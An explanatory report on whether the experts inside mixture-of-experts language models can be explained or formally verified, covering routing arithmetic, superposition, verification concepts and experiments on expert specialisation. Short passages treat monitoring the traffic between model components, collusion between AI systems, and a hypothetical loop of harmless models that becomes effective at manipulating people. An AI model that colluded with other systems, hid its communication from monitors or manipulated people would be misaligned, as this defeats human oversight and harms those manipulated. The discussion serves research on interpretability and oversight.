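# Whether the submodels of a mixture of experts can be explained or formally verified

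## What a mixture of experts is, and what explaining or verifying a part means

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model with several submodels and a router. For each input, the router determines which submodels contribute to the output and how much. The idea goes back to the late 1980s. It has since become the usual way to build very large language models, because such a model can hold far more parameters (the numbers set during training) than it has to use on any one input.

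Researchers have often suggested, usually tentatively, that a model divided this way should also be easier to explain or prove things about than one undivided network, because people could examine it one part at a time. For this to work, the parts have to be separate in practice as well as on the diagram. People also have to be able to explain a part or prove something about it, and those results have to carry over to the router and the whole system.

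### From local experts to sparse layers

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues described the arrangement that later systems have kept. When one network learns several subtasks, the adjustments that help with one tend to interfere with another, so the network learns slowly and generalises badly. To avoid this, they replaced the single network with several small "expert" networks and a "gating network", the older name for the router. The gating network reads the same input as the experts and assigns them shares that add up to one.

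Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight experts to classify the vowels in "heed", "hid", "hod" and "had", using recordings from 50 speakers for training and 25 others for testing. Two resonant frequencies represented each recording, so every vowel was a point on a flat chart, and each expert could only draw a straight line across that chart. In one run that they plotted, a single expert separated "heed" from "hid", two others together formed the slightly bent border between "hod" and "had", and the rest had almost no weight in the mixture. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly. Ordinary networks of similar size did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the training data.

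Anyone can see from the chart what such an expert does. The division of labour came from the training as well as the architecture. Earlier systems that learned their own division compared the blend of all the experts' outputs with the right answer. Under that rule, each expert learns to correct the error the others leave, so a change in one alters what all the others should do. Jacobs and colleagues trained the experts to work separately by comparing each one's output with the whole of the right answer, which made them compete for cases.

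In the 1991 design, every expert normally runs on every input, so doubling the number of experts doubles the computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided most of that computation by running only the few experts with the highest router scores. They also made the mixture one layer of a larger network, whereas most earlier mixtures had been the whole model. In one series of language models, each input used four experts from a pool that ranged from 4 to 4,096. The computation per word stayed about the same, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower with the largest pool than with the smallest.

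### One layer, worked through

The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The router first multiplies $x$ by a trained matrix to get one score per expert. Top-k routing keeps only the $k$ highest scores. The softmax function then raises the constant $e$ to the power of each remaining score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

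If three experts have router scores 2, 1 and −1, and $k$ is 2, the third expert gets a weight of zero and the computer never runs it. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the first two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert outputs 10 and the second outputs 0, the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 0, or about 7.3. In a real model the experts output vectors (long lists of numbers), and the same arithmetic applies to every entry. Some models take the softmax over all the experts before they select. In this example, that would give the first two experts weights of about 0.71 and 0.26, and the layer would output about 7.1 unless the model rescales the weights.

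Top-k routing also creates jumps in the function. Suppose the third expert would have output −10. It has no effect while its score stays below 1. As soon as its score passes 1, it displaces the second expert and takes a weight of about 0.27, and the layer's output falls from 7.3 to about 4.6. Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged these "theoretically scary discontinuities" and reported that they had caused no trouble so far. That is reasonable if the model only has to work on average, but less reassuring for someone who wants a proof that covers every input.

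Without correction, the router in the 2017 experiments kept choosing the same few experts, which then received more training and were chosen even more often. In one model, the busiest expert carried almost 18 times the average load. Adding penalty terms in training reduced this to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the average and also improved the model's text prediction. Such penalties, or other methods with the same purpose, are now standard, so the division of inputs among experts partly reflects the need to keep the hardware evenly busy. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with AI assistance, points out that an even load does not necessarily indicate useful specialisation.

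The sparse layer also differs from the 1991 design in that it adds the experts' outputs together, and training adjusts all the parts jointly to reduce the error of the final result. Jacobs and colleagues had tried to get away from this blended arrangement. By their argument, experts in such a layer have some reason to depend on one another, and calling them "experts" is not evidence that they are independent.

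### Expert layers and specialist models

The term "mixture of experts" refers to two rather different things. One is a type of transformer, the kind of network used in most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token, as a vector, through a stack of layers. Each layer of an ordinary transformer contains a feed-forward network, a simple block that processes one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts transformer replaces that block, in many or all of its layers, with a router and a set of smaller feed-forward networks. Below, "expert layer" means one of those smaller networks.

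*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls mixtures of experts "the dominant choice" for scaling large language models. One example is Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open model from the US start-up Arcee AI. It has 256 experts, of which four are active for any token, so it uses about 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters at each step, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The share of experts active for a token is called the routing sparsity. It is about 1.6% in this model, and a smaller share means sparser routing.

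A specialist model, by contrast, is a complete model for one domain, such as medicine or programming, and a router calls it as a whole. The two designs have largely separate literatures. Li's survey, for instance, excludes ensembles of external models. Specialist models resemble an older system by Hampshire and Waibel, which Jacobs and colleagues mention in a footnote. Hampshire and Waibel chose the subtasks in advance and trained each expert separately.

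The difference matters for both explanation and verification. A specialist model takes a question and returns an answer, and its developers can run it with the rest of the system switched off. An expert layer takes a vector from halfway through a computation and returns another vector, which the transformer adds to a running total and passes to the next layer, where another router chooses again. There are about 175 million ways to pick four experts out of 256, so a model can have a very large number of possible routes even if each expert is small. A specialist model has clear inputs and outputs, but it may have billions of parameters and expert layers of its own, so its internal computation can be as hard to follow as that of any other large network.

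### Neurons, and why they are hard to read

The smallest working unit in an expert layer is the neuron, which is one entry in the vector that an expert computes between its input and output. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) express a neuron's contribution as the product of its activation (how strongly it responds to the token), its fixed output vector, and the router's weight for its expert. A neuron that responds strongly can therefore contribute very little if the router gives its expert a small weight.

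Many neurons in an expert are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The same neuron might respond to legal citations, recipes and the word "north". If every neuron were monosemantic, responding to only one concept, we could explain an expert by listing its neurons and their concepts. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can store three concepts. If the neurons' activations are the two axes of a chart, the concepts can be three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, with one arrow along an axis. The network can tell the concepts apart as long as they seldom occur together. But one neuron takes part in all three concepts and the other in two, so neither represents a single concept.

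### What counts as explaining a part

In this report, an expert is explicable if people can give a description of it that they understand and that correctly predicts its behaviour on new inputs. The description has to be tested on new inputs because someone who looks at twenty texts on which an expert was active will nearly always find something they share, and a label based on that may not fit other texts that activate the expert.

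So the description has to be tested on inputs that were not used to write it. Herbst and colleagues automate this. One language model reads snippets of text on which an expert is highly active and proposes a label, and another model applies the label to held-out text, which yields a score. They don't treat selection by the router as enough to make an expert "highly active", because selection only gives the expert the opportunity to process a token, and it may still output a vector close to zero.

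A description can correctly predict when an expert runs and still be wrong about what it does. For example, an expert labeled "medical" may run on nearly all medical text but contribute nothing to its medical content, only the spelling of Latin endings. Researchers can test a description by intervening, which means removing the part or altering its output and seeing whether the model fails where the description implies it should. Zhou and colleagues do this with neurons. They switch off those that their measure ranks highest for a domain, and report that the model relies on them. A description that passes both the prediction and intervention tests can be called an explanation, though usually a partial one, because few descriptions account for everything a part does.

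### What counts as verifying a part

Formal verification proves that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. The specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. In symbols, take a submodel $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and, for each input $x$, a set $S(x)$ of allowed outputs. The claim to prove is

$$f(x) \in S(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

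For an image classifier, $X$ might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and $S(x)$ might contain only the label "stop sign". For a braking controller, $X$ might contain every combination of speed and distance in some range, and $S(x)$ the braking forces that avoid a collision. The right specification for an expert layer is much less obvious, because its output is a vector that no user reads. One can require the vector to stay within bounds, or to change little when the input changes little. These requirements are precise, but meeting them doesn't show that the model's final answer is good. Choosing $X$ is also awkward, because it could cover every vector the expert might conceivably receive or only those the router would send to it.

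Testing, unlike formal verification, checks only some of the possible inputs. A single failed test refutes the specification because it is a counterexample. But a greyscale picture of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades has more than $10^{240}$ possible versions, so even a million passed tests leave open whether the specification holds for the rest.

A verification method is sound if every specification it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove every specification that holds, among those it is built to handle. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete because they replace the network's exact behaviour with a simpler overestimate of its possible outputs. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that bounds the two terms separately can conclude only that the result lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove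 that the result stays below 0.5, and returns "unknown". Such an answer is not evidence that anything is wrong with the network. Complete methods avoid these answers, but the time they need can grow very fast with the size of the network.

A certificate is a narrower guarantee, for one input and a stated region around it. Some certificates are proofs, like the stop-sign claim above. Others hold only with a stated probability, and randomized smoothing is the best-known way to get them. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority vote. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no change to the input can overturn the vote. Because this distance is calculated from a sample of noisy copies, there is a small chance that it is wrong, typically fixed in advance at about one in a thousand. The certificate applies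 only to the voting procedure, not to the original model run once without noise.

An expert can be explained without being formally verified, and the reverse is also possible. One role that Herbst and colleagues describe for an expert is closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. If that label predicted an expert's behaviour on 95 of 100 new texts, and removing the expert led to unclosed brackets, the label would be a good explanation. It would still prove nothing about the other five texts or the next one. A verifier can prove that a small network's output stays between 0 and 1 for every permitted input, even if nobody knows what the network's neurons respond to. The vowel experts of 1991 are simple enough to be both explained and verified. Each is a line on a chart, which is easy to describe, and checking the four corners of a rectangle of sounds is enough to prove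 that the whole rectangle falls on the "heed" side of the line.

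## Why modular systems are said to be easier to explain and verify

The case for dividing a model into parts rests on four arguments: each part is smaller than the whole, each part has a narrower job, people can read what passes between the parts, and results about the parts can be combined into a result about the whole. Each argument depends on different conditions, and a real system may meet the conditions for some arguments but not others.

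### Smaller parts

Neurons affect one another, so the effort of understanding a network probably grows faster than the number of neurons in it. If the effort is proportional to the number of pairs of neurons, dividing a network of 1,000 neurons into five networks of 200 would cut the effort to about a fifth, because the number of pairs would fall from 499,500 to 99,500 (19,900 in each network).

The reduction in work can be much larger for formal verification. In many networks, a neuron is off and outputs zero if its input is negative; otherwise it is on and passes the input through unchanged. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network reduces to simple linear arithmetic, which is easy to check. But in the worst case, a complete method has to work through every combination of on and off neurons. Forty neurons have $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, while two separate groups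 of twenty have $2^{20}$ each, or about 2.1 million in total.

Both calculations leave out any interaction between the groups. If the behaviour of one group depends on the other, the verifier may have to combine every state of the first with every state of the second, which gives $2^{20} \times 2^{20} = 2^{40}$ combinations again. So the size argument holds only if the parts have few connections between them, or connections simple enough to describe separately. The experts in a transformer are connected through the router, the sum of their outputs and every later layer.

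The parts also have to be small enough in absolute terms, because dividing a model into experts doesn't help if nobody can explain a network the size of one expert. Sceptics raised this problem when mixtures typically had between ten and a hundred experts. A hundredth of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, is still a large network, and researchers could not fully explain even GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019.

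Each expert in current models is far smaller than a hundredth of the model, because developers divide each layer into experts separately. But the number of experts then becomes a problem, since a model with 256 in each of 50 layers would have 12,800 to explain.

### Narrower jobs

A part that handles only one kind of input should have less to explain and fewer inputs to check. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for specialist models. It proposes "expert orchestration", in which a router sends each query to the most suitable of thousands of existing models, and separate "judge" models rate the candidates on qualities such as factual accuracy and legality. The paper argues that specialists are easier to fix than a generalist because it is clearer what counts as a right answer in one domain, a narrower range of inputs needs far fewer tests, and human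 specialists can apply their knowledge more effectively. It adds that repairing one model does not change the others.

This is a position paper, and six of its ten authors list the company Martian as an affiliation. It says its framework looks at what models do well "rather than how they work internally", so it mainly supports the claim that modular systems are easier to test. It gives little reason to think that anyone could explain a specialist's internal computation or prove something about it.

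The corresponding argument for expert layers is about neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) made it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, while considering how to build competitive models without superposition. They wanted to list every concept that a network represents, which superposition makes very hard. Such a list would help show, for instance, that a model will never deliberately deceive, because that requires ruling something out across the whole network, including concepts that nobody thought to look for.

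One argument is that an ordinary network spends the same computation on every neuron for every token, whether or not the neuron responds. Computation spent on a neuron that is only useful for German is wasted on French text, so training can improve the network by giving that neuron other uses as well. A mixture of experts can hold many more neurons for about the same computation, so it gains less from giving each one several uses.

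Elhage and colleagues also considered an extreme case, which they thought was probably too optimistic, where a model uses computation only for the neurons that respond. If one neuron responds to legal citations on 1% of tokens and to recipes on another 1%, the model computes it on 2% of tokens. Two dedicated neurons, each active on 1%, would use the same amount of computation and would never confuse citations with recipes, so superposition would save nothing. They concluded from this that "we should expect MoE [mixture of experts] models to have less superposition".

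They were unsure how far one could push the idea, given the engineering constraints. They presented mixtures of experts as an example of why competitive models without superposition might be possible, but wrote, "We don't necessarily think that they specifically are the right path forward".

Real mixtures are also far from the extreme case. The router activates whole experts, and every neuron in a selected expert uses the same amount of compute whether or not it responds, so the incentive to share neurons returns within each expert. The argument works well only if the concepts that one expert handles occur on the same tokens and there are enough experts to keep unrelated concepts apart.

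Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the expectation on very small networks in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*. Each network had to compress and then restore a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero, with each number representing one concept. The undivided network had 20 dimensions to store them in, and the mixtures divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided network packed the most concepts into each dimension, and the mixtures packed fewer as the number of experts rose. But this superposition was useful, since the undivided network restored the lists more accurately than the mixtures did, and the difference became small only when there were many experts.

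This supports Elhage and colleagues' expectation, with two limits. Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition, but that doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret its neurons, because two concepts can have entirely separate directions and still each be spread over several neurons. The researchers also knew all the concepts in advance because they had put them there, and no such list exists for a language model. On real language models, Herbst and colleagues report that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in undivided layers.

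Less superposition might also make verification easier. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes more than tripled as superposition formed. When concepts overlap, an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many others. A network less sensitive to such changes is more likely to meet a specification that forbids them from altering its answer. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

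Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review attempts to work out the computations inside neural networks. They include mixtures of experts among the designs that might be easier to take apart. If there are enough experts, they write, "with sufficient activation sparsity, experts may become individually interpretable". They add that many attempts to train directly for interpretable activations, a wider group than mixtures of experts, have produced models that performed worse than ordinary ones and still allowed "superposition to sneak through". Even after taking a network apart, researchers have to work out what each part does and check that they are right.

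### Why training might not produce readable jobs

Sceptics reply that nothing in training favours experts whose roles people would recognise. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce an error that doesn't normally measure whether a person could name what an expert does. A router might divide tokens by punctuation or by their position in a word if that helped to predict text. The penalties used to spread tokens evenly across experts also affect this division, and they are unrelated to human categories.

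The blog post *Mixture of Experts* (2025) dismisses the idea that small subnetworks learn their own specialities as "a kind of anthropomorphism". It argues that mixtures work because they let developers add parameters without much extra computation. Some proponents of readable experts don't rely on ordinary training to produce them. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) describes MoE-X, which changes both the experts and the routing to make the parts more readable.

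A related objection is that the same argument applies to attention heads. Each layer of a transformer contains several of them, which work in parallel and carry information from one token to another. If dividing a layer into parallel parts were enough to make the parts easy to understand, attention heads should be easy to understand too, but attempts to explain transformers head by head have had only limited success. Anyone who expects more from experts needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to attention heads.

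Elhage and colleagues do give such a reason. An ordinary transformer runs all its attention heads on every token, so it saves no computation when a head has nothing useful to do, whereas a router can skip an expert. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that division alone produces readable parts, but weaker against their argument, which depends on saving computation. How much this difference matters in practice has to be measured.

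If experts turn out to be explicable, the finding will apply to models that people use. Chaudhari and colleagues name Qwen3, Mixtral and Gemini as examples of leading models built as mixtures of experts. Sceptics used to add that the question was academic because mixtures of experts could not compete. These models need much more memory than an undivided model of similar ability, and most developers run out of memory before they run out of processing time. The sceptics were wrong about adoption, but the memory problem remains. *Mixture of Experts* describes hardware that, when it serves only a few requests at once, often leaves most of its processors idle while parameters load.

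### What a narrow job does not guarantee

Giving a submodel a narrow job helps verification only if someone can state the job's limits and the router sends the submodel only inputs within them. If developers prove something about a medical model for a certain set of medical questions, the proof doesn't apply when the router sends the model a question about tax. Elhage and colleagues raise a similar problem for explanations. It may be possible to understand a network on a narrow range of inputs, but they want claims about safety to rest on an account that holds for all its inputs, including ones unlike its training data.

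A system with a narrow job can also have broad knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that people can restrict a system to one task without restricting what it knows about the world, and that broad knowledge can improve a task such as translation. Drexler counted this in favour of task-focused systems, but anyone who has to explain the translator must also explain that knowledge. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many specialist models will be derived from general ones. A medical model of this kind may still be able to write software or poetry, even if the router never sends it those tasks.

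### Readable traffic

Some advocates of modular AI argue that if a system has distinct parts with clear interfaces (the points where one part hands information to another), people can learn a lot from the interfaces even when the parts themselves are hard to understand. Similarly, an investigator who can force three plotters to communicate only through a chat channel she can read doesn't need to know what each of them is thinking, because any plan they share has to go through the channel.

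Drexler's report develops this view. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, one of which is the development of new services, and argues that general intelligence doesn't have to be a single agent with its own goals. He accepts that deep-learning methods are "opaque and may remain so", but locates transparency and control at the boundaries of services, where people can restrict the information and resources that each one receives. He says such approaches "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling very capable systems.

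Quirke and colleagues make a similar point about dividing a request among several models. One model might write a plan, a "supervisor" model might review it, and several specialists might carry out the steps. Each handover is a natural place to monitor the system, and no single model controls the whole task.

Monitoring the messages between submodels works only if everything that matters passes through the monitored channel and the messages aren't in code. Drexler considers collusion between advanced AI systems fragile and easy to disrupt, though he accepts that some conditions make collusion easier. His confidence depends on people designing the system with those conditions in mind.

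A more technical version of the argument applies to parts that exchange vectors. One part can use another's output only if a given pattern means roughly the same thing each time, so parts that work together should develop a consistent format. Someone who deciphered that format could then read every later message. This is plausible, but a format can be consistent without being simple enough for people to understand. Training also doesn't confine information to one channel if using another connection reduces the error. Software that programmers have optimised for years can similarly work reliably with no clear boundaries between its functions.

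How much people can read depends heavily on the kind of mixture. Specialist models can exchange ordinary text, but expert layers add their vectors to a running total that every later layer uses, so no separate message passes from one expert to another. The easiest thing to read in such a model is the router's record of which experts ran on which tokens, though it doesn't show what those experts computed. Some sceptics accept that this record could be enough to answer certain questions, and that removing a chosen expert in an experiment may be easier than finding and removing the equivalent neurons in an undivided network.

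Drexler's argument applies much better to specialist models than to expert layers. He says that useful structure comes from putting components together rather than from partitioning a unitary system. He also warns that end-to-end training, in which one process adjusts the whole system to improve the final result, tends to produce black boxes. A standard mixture-of-experts transformer is a single network that its developers divide into experts and train end to end.

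### Results that add up

Even a perfect explanation or proof for each part is only useful for the whole if the results fit together. Suppose that one part always produces an output in the set $Y$, and that a second part behaves acceptably for every input in the set $Z$. In symbols, with $A$ for the set of acceptable results,

$$f(x) \in Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad h(z) \in A \ \text{ for every } z \in Z.$$

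Suppose one proof shows that $f(x)$ is always in $Y$, and another shows that $h$ maps every input in $Z$ to an output in $A$. We can conclude that $h(f(x))$ is in $A$ if $Y$ lies inside $Z$. For example, suppose a sensor model is proven to always report a temperature between −20 and 60 degrees, and a heating controller is proven safe for every reported temperature between 0 and 50. Both proofs are correct, but they don't establish whether the system is safe when the sensor model reports −5.

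Mixtures add a further difficulty because the router blends the experts' outputs, and some properties proved for every expert do not hold for the blend. Suppose that a vehicle is heading towards an obstacle. One expert steers 30 degrees to the left and another 30 degrees to the right, and a verifier has proved that either course avoids the obstacle. If the router gives them equal weights, the average is zero and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Other properties do hold for the blend. For example, if every expert's output lies between 0 and 1, so does any weighted average whose weights are positive and add up to one.

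Quirke and colleagues claim that orchestration can provide "distributed safety guarantees" that a general model cannot provide alone. In support of using several judges, they cite Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that a majority of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

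$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

If all three judges make their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right only 90% of the time, no more often than a single judge. Models derived from the same model may well share its mistakes. Quirke and colleagues see deriving specialists from general models as a strength because it makes fuller use of the general models, but it also makes it harder to assume that the specialists' mistakes are independent.

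Critics of modular designs object more broadly that a system may not be explained and aligned (acting as its designers intend) even if its components are. Imagine that one model writes persuasive messages, another identifies the people most likely to respond, and a third measures which wording works best. Each does its job as described, and none has a harmful aim. Connected in a loop, they could become very effective at manipulating people, although manipulation isn't part of any model's description. To predict this, one would have to describe and test the loop itself, including how it chooses which model to call and how it uses the answers. Drexler accepts a version of this problem for his own proposal, and says that the conditions under which a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent need further study.

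## Testing whether the experts are separate parts

People can explain or verify an expert separately only if it does identifiable work on its own. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Although experts in the same layer share no parameters, two of them might be useful only in combination, or every expert might do a little of the work in every domain. The relevant property is functional modularity, which a group of experts has if it can do its own domain's work with the others removed.

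Researchers have tested whether the experts are separate parts by recording which experts the router selects in each domain, removing experts to see which abilities depend on them, and keeping only a few experts to see which abilities survive. Recording is the easiest of these methods but provides the least evidence.

### Which experts the router selects

If experts specialised in subjects, the router would tend to select one set of experts for mathematics and another for law. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for such sets in three open models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These models have 64 or 128 experts in a layer and select six or eight of them for each token. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed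 as many of the top experts as the model selects for one token.

The comparison used Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts score 7/9, or about 0.78. The average for each of the three models was about 0.87, so the lists for different domains were usually almost identical.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then searched each layer for a "standing committee", whose members had to be on the list in more than 80% of the domains and have a rank that was high on average and varied little. In the layers they present as representative, the committees had two to five members. Four of the 64 experts in a deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5% of the router's total weight, while two experts in a middle layer of OLMoE received 29.7%. In several domains, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" reliably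 went to committee members, while technical terms went to many experts. The researchers infer that a small core handles grammar and the framing of a problem, while the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

These figures may overstate the overlap. Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. If the prompts all end the same way, as multiple-choice prompts often do, the router receives a similar token each time, whatever the subject. The committees also depend on the number of active experts. When the researchers raised that number in OLMoE from eight to 12 or 16, fewer than 30% of the original members remained.

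*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) analyzed whole documents and also found that topics share experts a lot. It averaged the router's output over the tokens of each of 20 million web documents on 24 topics. It then compared the topics by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two topics use all the experts in the same proportions and 0 if they have no experts in common. In a standard mixture of experts, most pairs of topics scored above 0.6.

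Routing statistics show only where tokens go, not what the experts do with them. Researchers have to change the model to find out what it depends on.

### Removing experts

Removing an expert tests whether it is necessary. Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. The intact model answered 39% of the MMLU questions correctly. Suppressing the committee reduced this to 12% in a shallow layer, 9% in a middle one and 3% in a deep one. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

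The committee clearly matters to the model, but it is harder to say what for. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 3% suggests that without the committee the model could no longer give answers in a usable form, which is a more general failure than losing its knowledge of chemistry or law. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with removing random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often. Removing most of a layer's usual output might do similar damage whichever experts produced it.

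If the supposed chemistry experts are a separate part, removing them should lower the model's chemistry score and leave its history score roughly unchanged. A removal test can also miss an expert that the model uses. If two experts can both conjugate French verbs, removing either one may have no visible effect because the router sends the verbs to the other.

### Keeping only a subset

Keeping a few experts and discarding the rest tests whether those few are sufficient, which is closest to what an explanation needs. If 16 of the 128 experts in a layer can handle mathematics on their own, someone who wants to explain how the model does mathematics can study a model that contains only those 16.

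In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Min argued that mixtures of experts are modular in design but not in function. The relevant experiment is in the paper on EMO by Wang, Bhagia and Min, who trained a standard mixture of experts on a trillion tokens. The model had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, with eight active for each token. For each of 16 MMLU domains, they found the experts in each layer with the highest average router scores on sample questions, kept those and discarded the rest.

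The score fell by about 10 percentage points with 32 of the 128 experts left, and by about 15 with 16 left. The complete model scored 42.4% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points would leave it close to guessing. Neither a more elaborate method of choosing the experts nor further training of the reduced model prevented the sharp decline. When asked a simple arithmetic question about how long two friends had slept, the standard model with eight experts per layer produced a name and then the number 2005 over and over.

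The test has limits even when a subset passes it. It removes only experts, so the subset still relies on the attention heads and other shared parts of the model. The subset can also score well on average even if many of its individual answers differ from the whole model's. A subset that is sufficient for mathematics may also be able to do many other things. Wang, Bhagia and Min report each subset's score on its own domain, which leaves open whether the mathematics experts could also pass the law exam.

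### Why ordinary training mixes the work

Jacobs and colleagues argued that training the experts and the router together on their combined output makes the experts depend on one another. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) calls such experts "tightly coupled".

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), Krishnamurthy and Watkins asked whether a router trained in this way finds a division that people recognise when one is available. They began with six clusters of points on a plane, each a separate class, and two experts that could only draw straight boundaries. The router divided the classes cleanly between the experts, but it did so consistently only when training compared the blended output with the right answer. A version of the competitive rule of Jacobs and colleagues gave less consistent results, even though it was meant to make experts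 independent.

The clean division disappeared on harder data. Given images of handwritten digits and five experts, the router used only three of them and sent most images to one. It divided the sevens between two experts, and the nines as well. When Krishnamurthy and Watkins then combined six digits with six types of clothing, which look nothing like digits, the router sent the sandals and the fours to the same expert.

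They next checked whether a better division was possible. They trained five experts, each on one pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, then froze the experts and trained a router to choose among them. The router learned to send each digit to the right expert. They then froze that router and trained five new experts with it. The new system had a lower error rate than one built in the same way around the jointly trained router, and it also learned faster on the digits. So the router could represent a division that people could recognise, without making the system less accurate, but joint training had not found it.

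Krishnamurthy and Watkins suspect that an expert that learns quickly at the start attracts more of the examples and leaves the others with too few. When they gave two experts different learning rates, the faster one took more of the data throughout training. The networks were very small, and digits come in ten obvious classes, whereas there is no agreed list of the tasks involved in writing text. Still, the experiments show that a muddled division doesn't prove that no clear one exists.

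Load balancing seems an obvious remedy for experts that get too few examples. Krishnamurthy and Watkins tried it, and the router used the experts more evenly, but it still divided the twos and the sevens between experts. In large models, load balancing can even work directly against specialisation. A common penalty is

$$L = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert.

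Suppose a layer has four experts, of which one is active for each token, and a document about algebra uses two of them equally. If the penalty is calculated for this document alone, $f_i$ and $P_i$ are both ½ for the two experts in use and zero for the others, so the penalty is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. Spreading the tokens evenly over all four experts would lower it to 1, so training pushes the algebra document towards experts unrelated to algebra. Now suppose $f_i$ is calculated over many documents, and the documents about other topics use the other two experts. Every $f_i$ is then ¼, and the algebra document's penalty is 4 × (⅛ + ⅛) = 1 even though it still uses only two experts.

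Large training runs divide the text among many processors, and each processor normally calculates the load-balancing penalty from only the few documents it holds. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that this made training unstable when they also tried to keep each document within a limited set of experts. Pooling the counts across processors largely removed the conflict. The effect of load balancing therefore depends on how much text developers balance the load over.

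Wang, Xu and colleagues object to load balancing for a different reason. They think models naturally develop a central committee, and that forcing them to use their experts evenly may waste computation and reduce performance. They studied only finished models, so their claim about training remains a conjecture.

Some developers add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router chooses. These are meant to handle grammar and other common work so that the remaining experts can specialise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts in each layer, yet Wang, Xu and colleagues found standing committees among the experts that its router selects. Shared experts also run on text from every domain, so an account of how the model does chemistry has to include them.

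Wang, Bhagia and Min used a shared expert because it improved performance, but their comparison gave mixed results. In an early version of their model, the shared expert raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9% to 33.6%, but it lowered the score of every smaller subset they tried by 0.4 to 0.9 points before any further training. The differences are small, but they are what we would expect if common work moved into a part that serves the whole model.

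### Training experts to work in groups

EMO is an attempt to make the experts separate from the start. The remedy proposed in Min's abstract, ModMoE, is described in terms that closely match EMO, so the two names probably refer to the same method.

The method relies on the fact that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same domain. For each document, the router first works out its probabilities $p_t$ for every token $t$ and averages them over the document's $T$ tokens. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the document's pool:

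$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right).$$

Every token's active experts must then come from this pool. With a pool of 32, a document about tax law can use at most 32 of the experts that the router controls in each layer. Another document can have a different pool, and neither document needs a label. In early tests, a model trained only with pools of 32 did poorly with larger or smaller subsets, so Wang, Bhagia and Min drew a new pool size at random for each document.

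They compared EMO with the standard mixture described above, which had the same architecture and training text. Keeping only 32 of the 128 experts lowered EMO's performance by about one percentage point and the standard model's by about 10. Keeping only 16 lowered EMO's by about three points and the standard model's by about 15. The table gives EMO's average MMLU scores without further training.

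| Experts kept in each layer | EMO's MMLU score |
|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% |
| 64 | 42.5% |
| 32 | 41.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% |
| 8 | 36.1% |

In a shorter training run, EMO's subsets also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch. EMO used more distinct sets of experts for different topics than the standard model did, with similarities below 0.4, though mainly in the later layers. The early layers showed little division by domain.

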